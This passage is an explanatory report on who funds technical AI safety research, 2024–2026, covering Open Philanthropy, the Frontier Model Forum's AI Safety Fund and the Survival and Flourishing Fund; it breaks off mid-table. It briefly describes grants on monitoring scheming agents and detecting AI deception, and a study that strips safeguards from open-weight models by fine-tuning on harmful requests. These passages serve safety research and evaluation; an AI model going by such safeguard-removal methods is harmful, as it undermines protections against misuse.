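# New institutional funders of technical AI safety research, 2024–2026

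## Who paid for technical AI safety research before 2024

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to test and understand AI systems and to make them behave as intended. It excludes policy work, public advocacy and the training of newcomers, though the same donors often pay for these too. Until 2024, most of the money for this research that did not come from AI companies' own budgets came from one American grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. From 2024, other institutions, including an industry fund and several governments and foundations, began to fund the research or sharply increased their funding.

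Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, a public call for applications to do research the funder wants, gives an idea of what such money buys. Its headings include adversarial machine learning, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail; model transparency, the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it reaches its output; and sophisticated misbehaviour in large language models. Much of the field's work also consists of evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks.

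### What the work costs and who can pay

Most of the cost of safety research is staff. Researchers also need computing hardware and access to models worth studying, and for commercial models that means paying for use or reaching an agreement with the company that owns them. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimates total spending, as a rule of thumb, at twice gross salaries, so ten researchers earning $150,000 each cost $3 million a year. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits add about 30% to a gross salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. From tax returns, he found that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, both non-profit research groups.

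AI companies can fund safety research by employing the researchers themselves. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied guessed team sizes by salaries and overheads. The range is wide because these inputs were uncertain; for example, he put Anthropic's safety team at between 10 and 40 people. He thought the estimate was probably too low, since the companies spend far more on computing than non-profits do.

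Companies also offered money to outsiders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million fund. Two months later OpenAI announced $10 million in "fast grants" for academics, students and non-profits.

Governments paid mainly through universities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $10 million for AI safety research in each of 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that $20 million came from Open Philanthropy. Outside the NSF programme, McAleese estimated that academic funding from sources other than the usual philanthropists was perhaps $1 million a year. His bounds ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much research in neighbouring subjects is counted.

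In announcements, "funding" can mean a commitment (money promised to a programme), an award (money assigned to a named recipient) or a disbursement (money paid out). The same dollar can pass through all three stages, so adding them together can count it up to three times. The NSF's $20 million, for example, began as a commitment, became awards when the agency chose research teams, and becomes disbursements as the agency pays them.

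Multi-year grants can also make annual totals misleading. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. Counting the full award in 2021 makes that year's funding look unusually high. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), a survey of donors posted on an effective altruism (EA) forum, warns that organisations differ in how they account for such grants.

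### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and quickly became a second large donor. McAleese estimates from its grant database that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. The grants included $5 million to the non-profit Ought for its research assistant Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine at Cornell. In November 2022, many recipients learned that they would not receive all the money the fund had committed to them.

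The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, they referred to "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

Grants that had already been paid were also at risk. Reuters later found that some researchers at leading universities had never received the money the fund promised them, and that others were trying to repay their grants before they were ordered to, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. McAleese excluded donations after 1 August 2022 because the bankruptcy process required recipients to return many of them, and he warns that even the $32 million figure may be too high.

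When the Future Fund, the field's second large donor, failed, many of its recipients turned to the first, Open Philanthropy, which provided much of the rescue funding. Ajeya Cotra, who began making grants at Open Philanthropy in October 2022, wrote in a discussion of *New roles on my team* (2023) that she was soon working full-time on bailout grants for the Future Fund's recipients. Normal work resumed around the end of January.

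### One large funder and several small ones

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. McAleese counted about $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety since 2017, around 12% of everything it had given, including about $46 million in 2023. McAleese's post has an update note from January 2025, but both figures already appeared in the version of 2 January 2024, so the count ends with 2023.

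He compiled the figures from the public grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funds. In his year-by-year chart, he subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, another fund on his list, to avoid counting them twice. His definition of AI safety covers work on risks from advanced AI and excludes fairness, privacy and effects on employment. His examples for 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, and support for a programme that trains new researchers, so the $46 million covers more than technical research.

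The table sets it beside McAleese's other figures for the same year.

| Source of money | AI safety, 2023 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | awards; median grant $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | awards; median grant $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | awards; median grant $25,000 |
| Four AI companies' own safety staff | about $32 million | estimate from headcount and pay |
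| Universities and the NSF | about $11 million | an estimate plus a commitment |
| OpenAI's fast grants | $10 million | commitment |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | $10 million | commitment |

Only the first three rows are similar enough to add together. Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of their total, or somewhat more counting its contributions to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, was the only other philanthropic source of comparable size. Benjamin Todd, who had served as an evaluator in that fund's latest round, gave a similar estimate for the following year in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024). He wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that individual organisations often got 80% of their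 income from it.

The smaller funds shared backers and staff with other funders. Tallinn was also the main backer of Lightspeed Grants, which set out in 2023 to give away $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund belongs to EA Funds, a group of donation-financed grantmakers, and until 2023 the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million for each of two funds. Linch, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, reported that the fund had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September, which the match brought to $3.3 million, two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy.

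### Where the technical grants went in 2024

The forum post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) estimated how much Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety. Its author took the grants listed under risks from advanced AI, removed the policy grants, and sorted the rest by research topic. The total for 2024 was $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through a single request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Spending on all other technical topics had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and was on course for $10.8 million in 2024. The author worried that the field would learn a great deal about when dangerous systems appear but little about how to make them safe.

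The author classified most grants by their names alone and says there are certainly errors. The post's figures include the word "projected", which implies that the count ended before the year was over.

Open Philanthropy's own account differs a good deal. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the public database gives an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. He reported that the organisation had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. If the two sums are comparable, about half the technical money went to benchmarks, and other technical funding had fallen by closer to 60% than 83% since 2022. Berger called the pace of spending "too slow", and blamed trouble hiring senior staff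 and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The organisation's giving rose again in 2025 and 2026.

### Why recipients worried

When one funder holds more than half the money, its opinion of a project nearly determines whether the project exists. Todd guessed that organisations in the categories Good Ventures would not support could reach about 25% of the available philanthropic capital, and estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. These are one evaluator's estimates, though he had just spent a round comparing such applicants.

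Open Philanthropy's influence also affected people who had not been turned down. EA Funds said it separated partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some of its fund managers had been giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than even the Open Philanthropy employee who assessed EA Funds thought necessary. When one grantmaker defers to another, it adds money to the field but very little independent judgement.

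Funding also depended on the donors' wishes. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". According to *An update from Good Ventures*, these made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one field, and the foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. The foundation explained that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and said that the cuts did not reflect a judgment of the recipients' work.

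Good Ventures' cuts did not include technical safety research itself, but they did affect research into whether AI systems could have morally relevant experiences, and organisations tied to the rationalist community, which has long-standing links to AI safety. Asked whether the decision had led to lost funding, an employee of the research group Rethink Priorities described lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals and, more speculatively, on digital sentience. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong, complained in the forum discussion of the announcement that the policy amounted to a blacklist of certain methods and associations. Moskovitz replied there that he could not know every recipient and no longer wanted to be responsible for that community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if funding it seemed to do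 good on balance.

That sentence is the best evidence for the recipients' fear. A group could do work that its donor considered probably valuable and still lose its main source of income. A donor can also return to a field just as suddenly, as Good Ventures did in October 2025 when it became open again to funding research on digital minds.

Few of those involved defended this arrangement. In its note on the announcement, Open Philanthropy called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Moskovitz wrote that he wanted more donors to share the burden, by which he meant attention, stress and political influence as well as money.

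### The case for a single expert funder

Having several independent funders also has drawbacks. Few people understand the research well enough to judge technical proposals. EA Funds had trouble hiring grant managers and believed that Open Philanthropy did too. Lightspeed Grants drew about 600 applications in 2023 for its $5 million. If five funders each reviewed the same 600 proposals, they would need five times as many expert hours, and applicants would have to write everything five times. Berger makes a version of this argument for pooled funds, which combine several donors' money under one selection process. Such a fund can decide quickly, and recipients don't have to "cobble together funding from many different sources". EA Funds also expected that independence would require it to spend much more time fundraising.

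A participant in the Good Ventures discussion added that a field with many funders can no longer withhold money from projects that could discredit everyone. The commenter gave the example of FTX, whose fast, lightly checked grants they believed had paid for things that later made the whole movement look bad. This is a real drawback of having more donors, though it counts for less given how much damage FTX's own collapse did.

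The efficiency argument also depends on the expert funder having enough experts. In September 2023 Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working primarily on technical safety grants. Peter Favaloro, who took over the portfolio in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held the programme back too much over the previous year or two. Todd thought that such a large organisation, with so little time, would easily miss new groups asking for less than $250,000, as well as individuals and anyone who needed a fast answer. A single funder this short of staff does avoid duplicate reviews, but partly because it never reviews some proposals.

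## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, 2023–2026

The AI Safety Fund was the earliest of the new funders. In October 2023, four companies and four philanthropic donors promised more than $10 million for outside researchers to develop tests of advanced AI models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acting through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded. The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Later documents list Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. He and his wife Wendy finance that foundation, which later started its own AI safety programme.

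The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives only a combined total for all donors, so it does not show how much the companies contributed. The Forum usually gives the total as "$10 million+", but its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives $12 million.

The money was mainly for new evaluations and for red teaming, which the Forum defined as a structured search for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats in an AI system. This focus came partly from a pledge the companies had made to the White House earlier in 2023 to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that pledge.

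The Forum chose the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit consultancy founded in 1997, to run the fund. Meridian worked on climate, food systems and public health, among other subjects, and had experience as a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that holds and administers money for other people's projects. Using Meridian put some distance between the companies and the researchers who would test their products. It was probably also a practical choice, since the Forum was only then appointing its first executive director. The separation was never complete, because the committee that advised Meridian included experts from AI companies as well as independent experts and people with grantmaking experience.

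### Only deployed models

When the fund began its first grants in April 2024, it limited them to research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so applicants had to study a product near the top of the market.

The Forum did not explain the condition in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The condition was practical because an outside researcher can usually buy access to a released model without a special agreement. It also meant the companies did not have to open unreleased models to researchers they had not chosen.

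Read literally, the rule excluded much technical safety research. Researchers could not use a grant to test a model before its release, when a bad result could most easily delay or change the product, or to train their own small models to see how deceptive behaviour develops. The rule also excluded theory about systems that do not yet exist, so the FTX Future Fund's grant for alignment theory at Cornell would probably not have qualified. Researchers could study a model's internals only if the developer had published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the donor companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

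In November 2024, the AI Safety Fund published two requests for proposals (RFPs), one on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity. The biosecurity *RFP* (2024) relaxed the earlier requirement to study deployed versions of models, allowing projects on frontier models, their applications, or related tools such as biological design software. The fund invited researchers to build safeguards as well as tests. Suggested topics included unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, and protections that survive when someone modifies a published model. The cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) kept the requirement, as did a December *RFP* (2024) on AI agents and synthetic media.

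### Invited grants in 2024

For its first round, the fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. It had planned to name them in July 2024, but its update on the grants came out in November. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the recipients worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. They included SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Nemesys Insights, which built a test on bacterial weapons.

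The sum was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research that year, and it went to a kind of research Open Philanthropy already favoured.

### Open calls and the loss of the administrator

The fund's calls for proposals in late 2024 were open to universities, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission. Biosecurity and cybersecurity projects could request $350,000 to $600,000, and projects on agents up to $500,000. All projects had to finish within a year. The review criteria included each proposal's likely impact and feasibility, the team's qualifications, and its plans for peer feedback and for handling dangerous findings. The fund also offered to pass strong proposals on to other philanthropists if the applicant agreed.

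Several of the suggested topics were uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing a group that uses it with a group that doesn't. The AI Safety Fund asked cybersecurity applicants to use participants with realistic backgrounds and to compare AI help with other help, such as internet access or expert coaching. Without that comparison, researchers might credit AI with an improvement that a search engine could have produced.

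Applications closed on 20 January 2025 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and on 31 January for agents. On 12 May, before any awards had appeared, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It attributed its financial crisis to a shrinking pipeline of work and to policy changes that had hurt American non-profits. It would lay off most of its staff and planned to close by the end of September. The crisis was unrelated to AI, but it ended the fund's independence, which had depended on a contractor that earned most of its income in other fields.

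The Forum, which dates Meridian's announcement to June, then took over the fund. It awarded the grants in November 2025 and named the recipients on 11 December, almost eleven months after the first deadline. That is a long wait in a programme for testing current models, because an applicant who planned a study around the best models of January 2025 would have had to start with different ones.

The 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5.2 million in total, an average of about $473,000 each. The table lists each project's subject, based on the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

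| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | monitors for scheming by AI agents, without access to the agents' internals |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | oversight of networks of AI agents |
| Faculty AI | automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
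| FutureHouse | benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
| Morgan State University | human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | an "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and an uplift study |
| SecureBio | AI agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | cybersecurity risks from agents that can operate a computer |
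| University of Toronto | the role of sanctions in groups of AI agents |

The Forum lists synthetic content among the subjects of this round, and the December call asked for tests of watermarks and other ways to authenticate media. None of the 11 titles mentions either. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had both received money in the earlier round, so the open competition funded at most nine new recipients.

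### What the projects measured

SecureBio used its 2024 grant for the Virology Capabilities Test, the fund's best-known product. The test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says the purpose was to find out whether a model could give practical help to someone attempting dangerous virology. Troubleshooting is useful to test because much of it is know-how that people normally learn by working in a laboratory.

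Developers were still using the test in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new language model, reports that experts answered only 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly. Beam's developers left out 172 of the 279 questions because those need images. They also warned that the test measures relevant knowledge and does not show whether a model could help someone through a whole misuse attempt. A score above the experts' is therefore a reason for concern about what a model knows but weak evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

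The Forum tried to address that gap with a separate study, which it co-funded with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic prevention non-profit. Novices were to attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure. Half the novices would use a leading AI model, and the other half would have only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

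Nemesys Insights used its 2024 grant to divide a bacterial attack into a chain of steps and write about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model could help with each one, so that developers could see where safeguards mattered most. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said the data and papers were awaiting a review for potentially dangerous information. Gary Ackerman and colleagues published a paper on the framework's structure in December 2025. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in AI systems that do biological research, cites that paper.

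The link between money and publications is harder to establish for the 2025 grants. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, received its award for work on the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model under an adversary's control. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had already published a way to measure such a gap, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, in July, four months before the award. They removed the safeguards from models with public weights, for example by training a model further on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Before and after the removal, they measured how accurately the model answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and how often it complied with dangerous requests, and multiplied the two.

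A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 10% of the dangerous requests scores 0.07. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves its accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. Larger models know more, so their safeguards withhold more. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in tests on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

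SecureBio's 2025 grant was for testing AI agents, and its researchers later published work on the same subject. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks that combine biology and programming: designing DNA fragments, getting fragments past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Biologists with relevant training had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, respectively. Every model that the team could score did better than the median expert. In a laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote robot code that assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, though a person had to show it the error messages until the code ran.

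The human comparison rests on only 9 to 13 experts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the task of evading suppliers' checks, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. The refusals are a good sign for safeguards, but they leave the models' ability at that task unmeasured.

OpenAI and Anthropic referred to *ABC-Bench* tasks in documents about their models in 2025, so SecureBio had probably built at least some of them before its second grant arrived. FAR.AI had probably also begun its work on the safety gap before it received its grant. Both organisations were capable applicants with work under way, which made them safe choices but also makes it unclear how much of this research would have happened without the fund.

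### Companies paying for tests of their own products

A company that pays for tests of its own products has an interest in the results. It can influence the research without suppressing any findings, by choosing the questions or the researchers. A recipient who hopes for another grant also has a reason not to embarrass the donor.

While Meridian ran the fund, it had several answers to the concern that donors might influence the research. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. The calls for proposals stated that the fund was independent of its donors and that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. Reviewers favoured projects that would release their results openly and seek comment from other scientists, which would make it harder to suppress unwelcome findings. Half of the original donors were not AI companies.

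The fund lost the most important of these safeguards, its outside administrator, in 2025. Researchers had applied in January to a fund described as "independent of its funders", but they received their decisions from the Forum, which is the funders' own association. Its board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them responsible for policy or public affairs. Meridian may have completed much of the review before it closed, but the Forum mentioned only "a rigorous review process" and did not name the reviewers. The AI Safety Fund's handover notice, which survives in an unofficial copy, presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

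A safety test does little good if developers ignore it, and they are more likely to run one they helped to commission. *ABC-Bench* shows how this can work. Leading developers use its tasks to test their own models, and the results are not reassuring for them.

The FAR.AI grant is also some evidence against the suspicion that criticism would cost a group its funding. Dombrowski and colleagues had written that public documents did not suggest that leading open-weight developers, including Meta, tested their models rigorously. Four months later the Forum, whose board included a Meta executive, gave FAR.AI a grant. But Meta did not donate to the fund, and the companies that donated keep their best models closed, so research on the dangers of published weights harms their competitors more than it harms them. A grant to a group that had just embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

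If the companies' interests affected the fund, they most likely did so through the choice of subjects. Most of the suggested topics concerned what criminals, terrorists or malfunctioning agents might do with a model already on sale. The rule on deployed models kept researchers away from decisions about whether to release a model. A preference for evaluations is weak evidence of commercial influence on its own, because Open Philanthropy, which has no AI products to sell, had the same preference. The rule on deployed models is better evidence, because it suited the companies and hindered research.

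### No new grants in 2026

The fund made no publicly known awards after December 2025. The grant platform Manifund reported in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, that it had found no recipients or news from the fund in 2026 and that the fund appeared to be winding down. The Frontier Model Forum has not announced a closure. It says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that the remaining money is reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, but it lists no open call or date.

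The fund cannot have much money left. The two rounds came to about $9.2 million, so if it raised $12 million, at most $2.8 million remained before running costs. The Forum's executive director wrote in late 2025 that the fund had allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million.

The companies continued to pay for outside research. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists £5.6 million from OpenAI for its Alignment Project, which Anthropic and Microsoft also support. OpenAI's contribution alone exceeds the AI Safety Fund's total awards for 2025.

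## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger rounds, 2024–2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has existed since 2019, but it expanded in this period. Its first round distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its yearly total rose from $33 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2026, according to homepage figures reported by Manifund. The fund is mainly a process for choosing grants. Wealthy donors, whom it calls funders, supply the money and make the final decisions. Jaan Tallinn was the chief funder for most of its history.

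The AI Safety Fund chose its subjects in advance, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund consults about a dozen outside evaluators, called recommenders, on which applicants should get more money, whatever their subject. All its listed grants in 2025 were for general support of an organisation or research programme, so recipients could decide how to divide the money among salaries, computing and rent.

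### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders give each applicant a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do, rather than voting on applications. They specify the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good and, optionally, the shape of the curve in between. A group that urgently needs one more engineer might have a curve that starts high and soon drops to zero, while a large laboratory's might start lower and fall slowly. Recommenders read one another's notes, argue about them in meetings and revise their curves.

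The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much it values letting that person direct each additional dollar. Software then simulates spending the whole budget, $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and from there to the applicant whom that recommender values most. Each payment moves the recommender and the applicant further down their curves, where the next dollar is worth less.

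Suppose a funder has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The applicants are a benchmark group, an interpretability lab (which studies the internals of models) and a theorist who works alone. To keep the example short, the money is allocated $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each successive $100,000.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
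|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: benchmark group | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana: interpretability lab | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ana: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: benchmark group | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: interpretability lab | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: theorist | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns, and each takes account of what the other has already given. Ana first gives $100,000 to the benchmark group, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the theorist, which he also values at 10. Ana then gives $100,000 to the lab, because she values that at 9 and a second $100,000 for the benchmark group at only 8. Ben gives the theorist a second $100,000, his best remaining option, which he values at 8. The theorist ends up with $200,000 and the other two applicants with $100,000 each.

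Ana thinks the theorist's work is worthless, yet the theorist gets half the money. If the funder had averaged Ana's and Ben's scores instead, the theorist would have got nothing, because the theorist's first $100,000 would have scored 5, below the first two instalments for both the benchmark group (8.5 and 6.5) and the lab (7.5 and 5.5). If the funder had trusted Ana much more, and let her direct $300,000 and Ben only $100,000, the theorist would still have got $100,000. Ben can't gain influence by inflating his scores, because the software compares his scores only with one another.

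The 2025 round also had a simulated evaluator, the synthetic mean recommender, whose curves were the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' curves. A funder who deferred to it was therefore following the group's average judgment. It accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. That suggests many recommenders thought well of FAR.AI but few put it at the top of their lists.

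Finally, funders can change the amounts by hand and make grants that the process did not endorse, so its recommendations are very detailed but not binding.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, for example, the fund divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks (six people on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks), and 30 of the 88 recommendations got all their money from a single track.

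Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but only $46,000 of the institute's $1.61 million came from that track. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed the rest.

The S-process suits research in which experts disagree about what will work, because an applicant with an unusual idea needs to persuade only one person. A committee that needs a majority tends to pick applicants whom nobody dislikes, and it can miss the same unusual idea year after year.

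But a bad project also needs only one recommender's support. If each of twelve recommenders had a 5% chance of badly overrating a worthless project, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Discussion should lower that figure. Recommenders can also publicly disown a recommendation, as at least two did for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that still received a $667,000 recommendation. The funder's final adjustment is a stronger check, but it helps only if the funder knows enough to overrule an expert.

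### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months, a long time for a small group with salaries to pay, so the fund also makes faster awards called speculation grants. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget that Manifund puts at roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and each can approve requests on their own. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The speculators' combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025).

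Speculation grants are so named because they work like bets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* explains that, after a round, the S-process values the projects speculators have already funded, and each speculator's budget rises or falls accordingly. The fund calls these adjustments "impact futures". They reward speculators for guessing what recommenders will like, which gives speculators a reason not to back projects that only they believe in.

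A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. In 2025 the fund recommended $548,000 for METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and $120,000 of that had already arrived as a speculation grant. If the advance exceeds the recommendation, the recipient keeps the advance. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and public advocacy, received a speculation grant of about $434,000, but the fund recommended only $289,000. These excesses totaled $590,000 across the round, so the fund recommended $34.33 million but expected to distribute $34.92 million.

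Speculators also control entry to the rounds. Only a speculation grant guarantees an applicant a place, although recommenders can occasionally add someone without one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure leaves out applicants who were not evaluated because no speculator supported them, so it is not an acceptance rate. Recommenders only have to skim each eligible application, so an applicant also needs at least one of them to take a real interest.

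### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, under which the funder pays the recipient only as other donors give, up to a set limit. The recipient chooses a deadline and the matching ratio, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-process because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise as part of the benefit.

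To collect their full pledges, some recipients had to raise more from other donors than the fund had pledged. FAR.AI's pledge of $719,000 had a ratio of 0.25, so it had to raise about $2.88 million elsewhere. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a ratio of 3 for its $270,000 pledge and needed to raise only $90,000. The fund lists 29 pledges worth $8.83 million, and recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim them all. Another $0.88 million of pledges replaced the fund's earlier speculation grants. In total, $9.71 million, or 28% of the 2025 recommendations, depended on other donors.

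The fund's aims include diversifying donors and making recipients less dependent on the S-process, but the pledges may achieve less than the $15.4 million suggests. An established organisation that already expects several large grants can choose a low ratio and receive both the boost and the match without finding a new donor. The fund's announcement also sets no limit on who the outside donors may be, so a grant from Open Philanthropy might count. Small groups, which have the most to gain from new donors, have the least time to look for them.

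### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

The fund publishes an estimate before each round, and since 2023 the result has come in above the estimate every time.

| Round | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| 2024, general | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2024, chip hardware | $1–4 million | $4.1 million |
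| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |
| 2026, main | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

The results are recommendations or expected payments, and some may never become grants. The figure for late 2023 includes $9.62 million selected by Lightspeed Grants and added at Tallinn's request. Applicants who plan by the estimates will expect far less money than the fund gives, and some may not apply as a result.

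The 2024 general round introduced no obvious change of direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Benjamin Todd and the blogger Scott Alexander among the round's recommenders. The fund tells applicants that recommenders change from round to round, but some return. In both 2024 and 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on the Freedom Track and Irene Solaiman served on the Fairness Track.

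The second round of 2024 was for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are proposed security devices for AI chips. A flexHEG would monitor what a chip is doing and could block work that breaks an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-resistant casing would stop the chip's owner from disabling it. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties to an agreement could update the rules later. Two rival companies or countries could use flexHEGs to check each other's compliance without handing over their models. The research is technical, but it is mainly meant to enforce rules about AI development and does little to make a given model behave well.

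These two rounds came to about $24 million, but the homepage total for 2024 is $41 million. The remaining $17 million probably went through other channels, possibly including the Initiative Committee, which the fund set up that year to make grants without applications. By the homepage totals, the fund gave less in 2025 ($35 million) than in 2024, even though its main round was much larger in 2025, and the big increase came in 2026.

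### What the 2025 money paid for

The fund's 2025 list gives amounts but does not sort recipients by type of work. The count below puts the full amount of each recommendation, including any matching pledge, under the recipient's main activity. A separate row covers groups that combine technical research with other work, or whose research is at the edge of AI safety.

| Main activity | Recommendations | Amount | Share |
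|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | 14 | $5.5 million | 16% |
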